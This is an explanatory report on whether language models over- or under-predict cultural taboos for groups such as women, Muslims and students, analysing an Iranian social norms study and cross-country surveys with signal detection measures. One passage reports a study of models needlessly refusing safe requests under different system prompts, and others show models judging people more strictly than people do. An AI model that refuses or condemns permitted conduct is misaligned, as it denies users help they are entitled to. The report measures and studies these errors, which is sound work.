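# Do language models over-predict or under-predict cultural taboos, and for which groups?

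## What counts as over-predicting or under-predicting a taboo?

A taboo is a behaviour that a community treats as forbidden or shameful. People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about taboos, such as what not to bring as a gift or whether a woman can introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother. The models sometimes mistake acceptable behaviour for taboo, and sometimes approve of behaviour that members of the community would condemn. Researchers need a definition of "taboo" and a way to count mistakes before they can find out which kind is more common and whether that depends on the gender, religion or occupation of the person acting.

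Taboos are social norms, the informal rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a group. Many norms apply only to some members of the group, such as clothing rules that differ by gender (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). The English word "taboo" has covered such rules from the start. It came from Polynesia through accounts of James Cook's voyages. In one from 1785, quoted by Price (2026) in *Food Taboos in Archaeology*, the officer James King reported that women could not eat certain meats.

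Scholars disagree about how strong a prohibition must be to count as a taboo. *Taboos and Identity*, by the economists Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman (2011), defines a taboo as an "unthinkable" action, for which even the thought brings punishment. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes whatever a culture finds sensitive or inappropriate to do or discuss. "Forbidden or shameful" is broader than the first definition and narrower than the second. Members of the community in question are the natural judges of what is forbidden or shameful there, since outsiders can easily get it wrong.

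### Labelling a behaviour

To test a model, a researcher gives it a short description of a behaviour, usually with a setting and sometimes with facts about the person who acts. The model picks a label, and the researcher compares it with the label that people chose. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents an influential collection of 155,000 norms, each of which ties a behaviour to a scene. The same behaviour can have different labels depending on who does it and where. For example, drinking coffee is fine for a customer in a café but breaks a norm for the barista on shift or a child in a classroom.

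NormBank's contributors, all in the United States, labelled behaviours "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". Their disagreements show why the choice of judge matters. One contributor marked honouring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal and apparently knew the festival, while another who did not know it marked the same behaviour as unexpected.

The label "unexpected" combines the forbidden with the merely improbable. Ziems and colleagues define it as "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability". Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of. *The G-NORM Scale*, a paper on measuring gender norms, gives "most girls here marry before 18" as a descriptive belief and "most people here think girls should marry before 18" as an injunctive one. A behavior can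 be rare without being forbidden, like wearing ski goggles on a bus, or common despite disapproval, as bribery may be in a country where most people find it shameful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) similarly describes brushing one's teeth in the morning as a widespread habit that does not depend on what people expect of one another.

Herman Melville, in an 1846 book that Price quotes, reported that Marquesas islanders used "taboo" for anything against ordinary custom, even where no one had expressly prohibited it. A similarly broad use of the word still affects measurements of language models. *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), a study of Iranian norms, told the models that taboo means "Uncommon, atypical". The prompt left out the study's requirement that the behaviour also contradict prevalent cultural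 norms. If a model follows such a prompt literally and flags something merely rare, its answer will count as an error, partly because of the wording.

### The person who acts and the person who judges

Some descriptions include a demographic attribute of the person acting, such as gender, religion, occupation or being a student. Saffari and colleagues give the example of singing loudly and dancing at a bazaar, which in Iran is normal for men but taboo for women.

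This differs from persona prompting, where the researcher instructs the model to answer as a member of some group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) describes persona prompting as a way to steer a model towards the views of a specified group or person. The woman is the actor, the person whose conduct is judged, in "Is it taboo for a woman to dance at a bazaar?", but she is the judge in "Answer as an Iranian woman: is it taboo to dance at a bazaar?", which doesn't specify who is dancing. Replacing "woman" with "man" could change the answer to either prompt, but the two changes would mean different things. A model might portray women as stricter judges than men while treating women's own conduct no more strictly than men's. To learn whose behaviour a model flags too often, a researcher has to vary the attributes of the actor.

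### Counting the errors

If we treat every label other than "taboo" as "not taboo", each answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Model answers "taboo" | Model answers "not taboo" |
|---|---|---|
| **People call it taboo** | Hit | Miss |
| **People call it acceptable** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The usual scores all come from these four counts:

- Precision is hits divided by all the model's "taboo" answers (hits plus false alarms).
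- Recall is hits divided by all real taboos (hits plus misses).
- The miss rate is misses divided by all real taboos, so it equals 1 minus recall.
- The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all behaviours that are not taboo.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). A perfect score is 1.

F1 depends only on the number of hits and the total number of errors, so a model with 20 false alarms and 5 misses gets the same F1 as a model with 5 false alarms and 20 misses if their hits are equal. To tell whether a model over-predicts or under-predicts taboos, readers need to see false alarms and misses separately.

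He and colleagues build this separation into their test questions. They ask whether one can give a green hat to a Chinese man (no, because it implies that his wife is unfaithful) and then whether one can give one to a Saudi (yes). Their "over-sensitivity rate" is the share of wrong answers to questions like the second, where the behaviour is acceptable. This is a false-alarm rate, but it is probably higher than the rate for everyday conduct because the behaviours were chosen to resemble taboos.

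A model over-predicts taboos when it calls more behaviours taboo than people do, and under-predicts when it calls fewer. Hits count towards both totals, so the difference between the totals is the number of false alarms minus the number of misses. A model that makes equal numbers of these two errors therefore gets the total right.

A model that makes equal numbers of false alarms and misses can still have different rates of each. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 behaviours are taboo and that a model makes 60 errors of each kind. Its false-alarm rate is 60 out of 760, or 8%, and its miss rate is 60 out of 240, or 25%. In general, if a share *p* of behaviours is taboo and the two counts are equal, the miss rate is (1 − *p*)/*p* times the false-alarm rate. In the Iranian dataset, where taboos make up 24.0% of behaviours, Saffari and colleagues counted 118 false alarms and 115 misses, which implies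 a miss rate about three times the false-alarm rate.

### When the errors of two groups cancel

A total can also hide opposite errors for different groups. An invented test might include 100 behaviours by women and 100 by men, with 30 taboo in each set.

| | Women | Men | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real taboos | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Model's "taboo" answers | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Hits | 24 | 18 | 42 |
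| False alarms | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Misses | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 3% | 13% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The model predicts "taboo" 60 times and there are 60 taboos, so overall it looks balanced. But it over-predicts by ten for women and under-predicts by ten for men. The F1 scores for the two groups are nearly the same, so reporting F1 for each group would have suggested that the model handles both about equally well.

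### Telling taboos apart, and answering "taboo" readily

A model can have a high false-alarm rate for two reasons. It may be bad at telling taboos from acceptable behaviour, or it may tell them apart well enough but answer "taboo" on weak evidence. Psychologists separate these causes with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, illustrate the idea with juries. Instructions about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish guilty from innocent defendants.

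The theory assumes that each behaviour produces some amount of evidence that it is taboo. Real taboos produce more on average, but the amounts vary, and the distributions for taboo and acceptable behaviour overlap. The model answers "taboo" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion makes the model miss fewer taboos but flag more acceptable behaviour, and raising it does the opposite. Both errors can fall at once only if the distributions overlap less.

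Two numbers describe this. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. At 0 the model cannot tell taboos apart at all. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point where the distributions cross. A negative *c* means a readiness to answer "taboo", and a positive *c* means reluctance. If *H* is the hit rate (the same thing as recall) and *FA* the false-alarm rate, then

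*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

In the invented test, *d′* is about 1.59 for women and 2.16 for men, while *c* is about −0.05 for women and 0.82 for men. The large gap in *c* means that the model flags men only on much stronger evidence. It also seems somewhat better at recognising men's taboos, but that estimate is based on two false alarms, and a third would lower *d′* to 1.97. Statistical tests are needed to judge whether such a gap is more than chance.

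The model over-predicts taboos for women even though their *c* is almost exactly neutral, again because taboos are a minority. A neutral criterion gives equal error *rates*, and when 70 behaviours are acceptable and 30 are taboo, equal rates produce more false alarms than misses. To predict the right number of taboos, a model with this sensitivity would have to lean slightly towards "not taboo". So over-prediction and a readiness to answer "taboo" are related, but neither strictly implies the other.

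Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied signal detection theory to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. The average criterion *c* was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. Sensitivity changed much less. *Represented but misread* (2026) likewise concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. Taboo judgements probably behave the same way, so a finding that a model over-predicts taboos would hold only for that model under the prompt tested, and another wording might reverse it.

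The formulas assume, however, that the evidence varies equally for taboos and for acceptable behaviour, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that this cannot be tested with yes/no answers alone. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption for three models on factual questions and found that it was false for all three. When the assumption is false, *d′* changes with the criterion even if the overlap stays the same. Part of the difference in sensitivity between men and women in the example could therefore be an artefact.

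### Who bears the cost

A miss harms the user who trusts the answer and often someone else too, as when a traveller gives the green hat to a host. For the user, a false alarm may lead only to a needless refusal or the loss of a harmless pleasure. It does more harm to the people whose behaviour the model describes, particularly if a company uses the model to screen posts or advise staff. In the invented test, the model would wrongly label 16 of women's 70 acceptable behaviours as taboo, compared with 2 of 70 for men. It would miss 12 of men's 30 real taboos, twice as many as for women.

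## What did the study of Iranian social norms find?

Saffari and colleagues counted 118 false alarms and 115 misses in their test of Iranian norms. The false alarms "particularly" involved females, teachers and Muslims, while the misses especially involved non-Muslims, females and students. Taken at face value, these patterns mean the model was too strict with Muslims and teachers, too lenient with non-Muslims and students, and wrong in both directions about women.

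The reliability of these lists depends on who decided which behaviours were taboo, what the prompt told the model, and how often each group came up. The study appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the researchers had queried the models in October 2024.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers had Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, draft short descriptions of norms. Three native speakers of Farsi (Persian, the main language of Iran) reviewed and edited the drafts and threw out any that were irrelevant, repetitive or nonsensical. This left 1,699 norms, in Farsi and in English translation. The team's repository, *Iranian Social Norm Dataset (ISN)*, gives these examples:

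| What happens | Where | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An unmarried Muslim woman gets her father's permission to marry | At the wedding | Expected |
| A Muslim hands out food as a votive offering | In a mosque | Normal |
| A woman goes out with no hijab at all | In the street | Taboo |

The dataset covers 197 settings. Each norm also has a scope, which is "specific" if the norm is closely linked to Iranian culture and "general" otherwise. The specific norms make up 44.1% of the dataset and include all three examples. Only 522 entries, fewer than a third, include any information about the person who acts.

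The three labels are adapted from those of NormBank, the American collection of norms. The numbers of behaviours in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Label | Definition | Share | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Widely accepted and in line with Iranian norms | 44.9% | 763 |
| Normal | Tolerated, but not necessarily common or preferred | 31.1% | 529 |
| Taboo | Uncommon, atypical and contrary to prevalent norms | 24.0% | 407 |

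"Expected" and "Normal" both count as "not taboo" here, so there are 1,292 acceptable behaviours and 407 taboos.

Three Iranian university students living abroad, two men and one woman, labelled the norms independently, and the majority decided each label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With these label shares, two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 36% of the time, so a kappa of 0.56 means that two annotators chose the same label for roughly 72% of the norms.

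Agreement on taboos was 76%, so the annotators disagreed about many of the labels that the study treats as correct. Some of the model's "errors" may match the judgement of the annotator who was outvoted. The two men could also outvote the woman on whether a woman's behaviour was taboo. And students who have left Iran may judge more leniently than the grandmother in the study's title would. If they do, many people in Iran would condemn some of the behaviours counted as false alarms.

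Claude helped draft the norms, so it also influenced which people were paired with which behaviours. A model that associates women with veiling and parental consent will draft norms about women on those subjects. The native speakers could correct or delete these norms, but a set of norms can give a lopsided picture of women's lives even if each one is accurate. According to the repository, generation by language models may have introduced biases.

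*PSN* (2024) presented a forerunner of this dataset, a collection of Persian social norms. According to its repository, *Persian Social Norm Dataset*, it had 1,760 entries and 334 settings, and 21.2% of its norms were taboo. Two annotators labelled each norm, and a third settled disagreements. The earlier dataset put details about the person in a general "context" column, while the later one gives them separately.

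The prompts for the earlier dataset asked for norms whose label changes with the context, and for norms that are common in Iran but might surprise foreigners. The second kind is likely to cause false alarms, because the behaviour is acceptable but looks odd to an outsider. If the later dataset kept many of these norms, its false-alarm rate will be higher than the rate for ordinary Iranian life.

### How well the models did

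The six models included GPT-4o from OpenAI, Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral, and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They had to choose one of the three labels for each norm. The researchers asked in English and in Farsi, with and without the words "in Iran". The repository reports these F1 scores, which cover all three labels:

| Model | English, with "in Iran" | Farsi |
|---|---|---|
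| GPT-4o | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.611 | 0.531 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.578 | 0.532 |

The best result in the study was 0.611. The models did significantly worse on norms specific to Iran than on general ones. Adding "in Iran" improved the English results but not the Farsi ones. Perhaps a question in Farsi already suggests Iran, so naming the country adds little.

More surprisingly, all three models in the table did worse with Farsi prompts than with English prompts that named Iran. *We Politely Insist* (2025), which tested models on *taarof*, the Iranian ritual of polite offers and refusals, found the reverse. Performance improved when the prompts were in Farsi, and GPT-4o's score rose by 33.1 points. Neither language is therefore a neutral test of what a model knows about Iran. The two results are compatible if Farsi helps models with customs that people mostly discuss in Farsi but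 makes other tasks harder, such as following the definitions of three labels.

### What happens when "Normal" drops out

The models did worst on the middle label, "Normal", which some hardly recognised at all. This greatly lowered their overall scores. A hypothetical model that labelled every expected behaviour and every taboo correctly but never answered "Normal" would score highest by labelling all 529 normal behaviours "Expected". Its F1 would be 1 for "Taboo", 0.74 for "Expected" and 0 for "Normal", which averages 0.58, or 0.57 when the labels are weighted by size. GPT-4o and Mixtral scored only about 0.03 more than this.

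A low three-label score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise taboos. When a model misses the middle label and calls a tolerated behaviour "Expected", its overall score falls but it has made no taboo error. Calling the behaviour "Taboo" instead is a false alarm, which can make the model look strict.

In the run that Saffari and colleagues analysed, the model treated most "Normal" behaviours as acceptable. It raised 118 false alarms in total, so even if all of them were for "Normal" behaviours, it flagged only 22% of the 529 behaviours with that label as taboo.

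This also limits how many errors the prompt's loose definition of taboo, "Uncommon, atypical", could have caused. A model that applied it literally would have flagged a large share of the tolerated but rare behaviours. The definition may still have caused many of the 118 false alarms, but the model clearly did not treat everything unusual as taboo.

A model can miss a taboo by giving it the middle label, "Normal", which suggests that people would put up with it, or by calling it "Expected", which suggests that they would approve. Each counts as one miss, but the second error is more serious. A model that seldom answers "Normal" will make more of its misses by answering "Expected", and a traveller who relies on it will be more confident in the wrong behaviour.

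### How often the model was wrong

The published error counts and label shares are enough to reconstruct the full table for the analysed run. The figures in this table and the rates below it are calculated from those numbers, not reported by Saffari and colleagues.

| | Model answers "taboo" | Model answers "not taboo" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People call it taboo** | 292 | 115 | 407 |
| **People call it acceptable** | 118 | 1,174 | 1,292 |
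| **Total** | 410 | 1,289 | 1,699 |

The model flagged 410 behaviours as taboo, and the dataset contained 407 taboos, so overall it neither over-predicted nor under-predicted. But it missed 28% of the taboos (95% interval about 24% to 33%) and wrongly flagged only 9% of the acceptable behaviours (about 8% to 11%). Sampling error can't explain the difference between these rates.

In signal detection theory terms, the model had a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.91 and a criterion *c* of about 0.38, so it was somewhat biased against answering "taboo".

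That reluctance is reasonable when acceptable behaviours outnumber taboos by more than three to one. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the criterion that minimises total errors is ln(1,292/407) divided by *d′*, or about 0.61. A model with the same sensitivity and this criterion would have labelled even fewer behaviours taboo. It would have made about 77 false alarms and 148 misses, for a total of 225 errors instead of 233.

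The best criterion shifts again if one kind of error costs more than the other.

### Did the prompt mention Iran, or the person?

The error counts also help identify which prompt produced them, since each run has its own F1 for taboos. GPT-4o's English run with "in Iran" scored about 0.81. With 233 errors, that score would require 497 correctly identified taboos, because 2 × 497 / (2 × 497 + 233) = 0.81. The dataset has only 407 taboos, so the errors cannot come from that run.

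The 292 hits and 233 errors give an F1 of 0.715. This matches GPT-4o's default English run, in which the prompt did not name Iran. It also matches a run with a second, free-form prompt, which named Iran but whose printed template has no place for the person's attributes. (The results for the two templates probably contain at least one mistake, since Aya's English scores are identical under both.) The default run is the more likely source, because an analysis by gender and religion makes more sense if the model was given them, but either source undermines the lists of groups.

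If the errors come from the default run, GPT-4o judged behaviours without being told the country, and the researchers compared its answers with Iranian judgements. Answering "not taboo" for a woman with no hijab in the street would then count as a missed taboo, though it would be correct for most of the world.

Later models seem to default to American norms when the prompt doesn't name a country. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models rate the acceptability of 150 everyday scenarios, both for named societies and with no society named. For three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest.

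GPT-4o was not among the four models, and the scenarios they were given involved ordinary behaviour such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper. The Iranian norms contain more clues to the setting, since a mosque or a votive offering at least suggests a Muslim country. GPT-4o probably inferred the setting correctly for some norms and not for others. If so, its misses include both real gaps in its knowledge of Iran and sensible answers about somewhere else.

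Adding "in Iran" to the prompt reduced the total number of errors by between 18% and 44%. The default run had 233 errors. With 407 taboos, the F1 of 0.81 for the "in Iran" prompt implies between about 130 errors (if all were misses) and 191 (if all were false alarms). The scores alone don't show which kind of error fell more, or whether the remaining errors still involved the same groups.

If the errors come from the free-form run instead, the model's input included the country but may not have included the person's gender, occupation or religion. Without the gender, the model could not have treated women differently for being women, except where the behaviour itself revealed it. Women could still appear on both lists, because the model would have to give the same answer for both sexes. Dancing at a bazaar, for example, is taboo only for women, so the answer "not taboo" would be a miss for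 women. Where a norm is stricter for men, the answer "taboo" would be a false alarm for women.

One of the study's examples of an error, travelling without a spouse's permission, raises the same difficulty. The label may well depend on whether the wife or the husband is travelling, so a model's answer can reveal something about how it judges women only if the model is told which.

### How many errors could each group account for?

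Even if the model saw every attribute, the lists involve few cases. Gender appears in 161 entries, religion in 158 and an educational role, such as student or teacher, in 95. If the errors were spread evenly over the dataset, these entries would have contained the following numbers:

| Attribute | Entries | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 161 | 11 | 11 |
| Religion | 158 | 11 | 11 |
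| Educational role | 95 | 7 | 6 |

Each row combines all the groups under that attribute. The religion row, for example, covers Muslims, Christians, Jews, Zoroastrians and people marked only as "Not Muslim". A single group, such as teachers, might therefore account for three or four false alarms. The true numbers may be higher, but chance strongly affects counts this small. When 11 errors are expected, anything from about 5 to 18 is unremarkable.

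Saffari and colleagues do not report how many entries each group has, or how many of those are taboo. Without these counts, "particularly females" could mean that the model does badly on entries about women, or only that the dataset has many such entries. A large group tends to contribute many errors of both kinds, which could explain why women are on both lists.

The balance of errors for a group also depends on how many of its entries are taboos. Suppose that 100 entries concern women and that the model has the same error rates on them as on all other entries, missing 28% of taboos and wrongly flagging 9% of acceptable behaviours. If 60 of the 100 are taboo, it will make about 17 misses and 4 false alarms. If only 20 are taboo, it will make about 6 misses and 7 false alarms. The model would seem too lenient about women in the first case and too strict in the second, even though its error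 rates are the same in both.

This could account for the rest of the pattern too. Norms about non-Muslims in a Muslim country may often concern things they should not do, and norms about students are often classroom prohibitions, so a model would have many taboos to miss for both groups. Norms about Muslims and teachers may more often describe acceptable behavior, which would give a model more chances to predict a taboo where there is none. The published data file has a separate column for each attribute, so anyone can count the taboos for each group. To count the errors, a researcher would have to run a model again, because the repository lists the data but no model answers.

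In two more of the study's examples, a non-Muslim reading the Quran and the use of phones in class, the behaviour is closely tied to the person doing it. Phone use in class nearly always involves a student or a teacher, so a model that misjudges the norm may be wrong about students or just wrong about phones. Telling these errors apart requires a counterfactual swap, which keeps the behaviour the same and changes the person.

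Whether the model's answer to the Quran example is an error may depend on how much weight the definition of a taboo gives to "uncommon". It is uncommon for a non-Muslim in Iran to read the Quran, but it is much less obvious that the community forbids it or finds it shameful.

The attributes might also appear with norms that are hard for other reasons. The models were significantly worse on norms specific to Iran. If entries that describe a person are more often specific to Iran, as all three examples in the repository are, the models will make more errors on the described groups even when the description doesn't affect their answers. Comparing women's entries with men's entries of the same scope would reduce this problem, though with 161 entries there would be few to compare.

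The study gives good reason to think that GPT-4o, under the prompt analysed, made both errors in nearly equal numbers, but that the share of taboos it missed was much larger than the share of non-taboo norms it labelled taboo. The study's findings about particular groups are tentative but worth testing.

### Newer tests of Iranian norms

A team at Georgetown University (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) has since run newer models on the dataset, but without the taboos. In *TARAZ*, they turned the "Expected" and "Normal" norms into short questions in Farsi, such as one whose answer is bargaining at the bazaar. They dropped general norms and duplicates, which left 535 questions.

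Fifteen models answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3 got 44% right, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each got about 42%. The models adapted to Persian all scored below 16%.

The leading models did far better on everyday questions about Iranian life than on the norm questions, with GPT-5 getting 72% and Claude Opus 4.1 getting 82% on the everyday set. Part of the difference is probably due to the marking, because the everyday questions had 3.7 acceptable answers on average and the norm questions had only one, even though social situations usually allow more than one sensible response. The judge was also rather strict, wrongly rejecting nine answers and wrongly accepting three in a check of 70 everyday answers.

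Iranmanesh and colleagues prefer a different measure, the similarity in meaning between two answers, but its results on the norm questions look odd. For 14 of the 15 models, the similarity score is exactly five points higher than the judge's score. Two separate measurements are very unlikely to differ by the same amount, to three decimal places, for so many models, so the similarity scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

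The low scores suggest that newer models still lacked much specific knowledge of what Iranians do in particular settings. The scores don't measure the balance between false alarms and misses, because a model could fail to name bargaining as the custom at a bazaar and still correctly classify it as allowed.

*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) provides evidence on the direction of error. It tests seven small models on DivanBench, a set of questions about Iranian customs and superstitions that includes a pair of scenes for each of 81 concepts. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room during a family gathering. The younger relatives stand up in the first scene and greet her warmly from their seats in the second. The model has to judge whether they acted according to Persian tradition. Every prompt described the model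 as an expert on Iranian culture and so specified the country, unlike the prompts in GPT-4o's default run.

Accepting a violation is comparable to a miss, and rejecting the customary behaviour is comparable to a false alarm.

| Model | Violations accepted | Customary behaviour rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 81% | 16% |
| Dorna2-8B | 70% | 9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 8% |
| Aya-8B | 62% | 43% |
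| Gemma2-9B | 57% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 26% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 27% | 37% |

Six of the seven models, all except Llama3.1-8B, made the permissive error at a higher rate than the other error, as GPT-4o did in the Iranian study. The gap between the two rates was wider than GPT-4o's in five of the six and about the same in Aya-8B.

These results may not fully carry over to taboos. Staying seated when an aunt comes in, for example, is bad manners, but few people would call it forbidden. Sakhaeirad and colleagues also wrote the scenes from their own experience of Iranian society, and no outside annotators checked the answers. The most serious problem is that "yes" always meant "acceptable", so a model that tends to say yes would look permissive whatever it had learned about Iran. The researchers themselves interpret the asymmetry as a bias towards agreeing. Question format can matter this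 much. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common error about whom a norm binds reversed between formats.

One comparison in the table supports the idea of a bias towards "yes". Dorna2-8B is Llama3.1-8B with further training on Persian text. After this training, the model rejected 30% of violations, down from 73%, and Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the training damaged its reasoning about culture. But the model also accepted 91% of customary behaviour, up from 63%.

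If rejecting a violation counts as a hit, sensitivity fell from about 0.94 to 0.82, while the criterion rose from about −0.14 to 0.93. The Persian training therefore only slightly reduced the model's limited ability to tell customs from violations. Mainly, it made the model much more likely to approve, so a model that had leaned slightly towards false alarms now missed most violations.

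## Do models judge behaviour more strictly than people do?

The Iranian tests mostly found models leaning towards approval, but the largest comparison across countries found the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues asked four leading models to estimate how people in 90 societies rate everyday behaviour. All four put the ratings too low on average, which means they overestimated how strict people are.

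### Ratings from 90 societies

The human ratings come from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which surveyed 25,422 people. Participants rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The models had to predict the average rating that people from a named society would give.

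| Model | Average offset | Compression | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.32 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The offset is the model's estimate minus the survey average, so a negative number means the model was too strict. Compression is the spread between societies in the model's estimates divided by the spread in the human ratings. In all four models' estimates, societies differed less than half as much as they did in the human ratings. The correlation shows how well a model distinguished stricter societies from more lenient ones on the same scenario, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

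GPT-5.4's offset is 13% of the length of the scale and Claude's is about 4%. The newer GPT model was the stricter one, so strictness doesn't simply fade as models improve. (GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 did not, which may also have made a difference.)

Part of the offset may be due to who took the survey. The researchers used convenience samples, recruiting whoever they could reach. In the average society, 70% of respondents were students and the average age was 28. If young, educated people are more permissive than the rest of their society, a model that estimated the whole population's norms correctly would look too strict. Eriksson and colleagues point out that their samples' results on three values, such as belief in God, correlate at 0.73 to 0.85 with those of representative surveys. But a correlation would be just as high if every sample were half a point too permissive,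 because it isn't affected by a shift that all the societies share.

Old training text is another possible cause, since some norms have loosened, but it probably explains little of the offset. An earlier survey, from around 2000, covered 26 of these societies and 120 of the scenarios, and only 56% of those scenarios became more acceptable between the two surveys.

GPT-5 is stricter than people mainly about behaviour that people already dislike. Within each society, the models' ratings of the 150 scenarios correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.83 to 0.87), but they were 1.33 to 1.58 times as spread out. For GPT-5, this implies that the estimate falls by about 1.36 points (0.86 × 1.58) for each point that people's ratings fall. Combined with the average offset, this means GPT-5's estimate will typically be about 0.9 points too low for a behaviour that people rate 1.5 points below their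 society's average, and about 0.2 points too high for one they rate 1.5 points above it.

### How strictness and compression combine

Compression concerns differences between societies, not between behaviours. Suppose a behaviour has a world average rating of 0, with people in a strict society rating it −1 and people in a lenient society rating it +1. A model with roughly the distortions in the table above would halve both ratings and then lower them by 0.3.

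| | Strict society | Lenient society |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| After halving | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| After lowering by 0.3 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Error | 0.2 too lenient | 0.8 too strict |

The two distortions nearly cancel in the strict society but add up in the lenient one. This model would therefore look slightly permissive if tested only on strict societies, and much too harsh if tested only on lenient ones.

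The example makes the models look more accurate than they are, because it assumes that they can tell which society is strict. With correlations of 0.23 to 0.33, they often can't. Eriksson and colleagues also measured how much of a society's departure from the world average each model reproduced. Averaged over all 90 societies, their regional figures give between 20% and 33%. If the model in the example reproduced 25%, its estimates would be −0.55 for the strict society and −0.05 for the lenient one. The first is only about half as strong as the strict society's actual disapproval, and the second is a slightly negative rating for behaviour that the lenient society accepts.

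More generally, let *d* be a society's departure from the world average, *k* the share of it that the model reproduces, and *b* the model's overall strictness. The error is then

−*b* − (1 − *k*)*d*

A model is too lenient (a positive error) when a society's rating is more than *b*/(1 − *k*) below the world average. This threshold is about 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.80 for GPT-5.4, so Claude should be too lenient about many more societies, even though both models are too strict overall.

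*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study with a similar pattern, in which the models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations. Compression would produce this pattern if these moral concerns are weaker than average in the West.

Apart from the overall offset, the four models' errors were smaller in societies that score high on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But most of this gradient disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how typical a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. All four models also reproduced more of what is distinctive about Asian societies than about Western ones, although the margins of error overlap. The models may do well on rich countries partly because those countries have fairly typical norms, which a model can match without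 capturing what sets each country apart.

### Kissing, flirting and local languages

The models predicted differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate for behaviours that survey participants associated with vulgarity. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind, so the training text contains more about them.

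This is mildly encouraging for taboos, many of which concern sex and the body. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only 15 behaviours and the survey left out kissing in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where the answers might have been especially informative.

Prompts in local languages made the models slightly more accurate. For 16 societies, including Iran, Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios in a language of the original survey. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and the correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The effect on compression was larger. Claude Opus 4.6's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, fairly close to the human spread.

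But Claude's correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so much of the new variation did not match people's ratings. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a good test because participants in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the real differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Changing the language seems to change a model's ratings without making them reflect the particular society much better.

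### Estimating American norms

Models are much more accurate about the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that 555 Americans had rated from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of participants, even after the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers to match the human scale.

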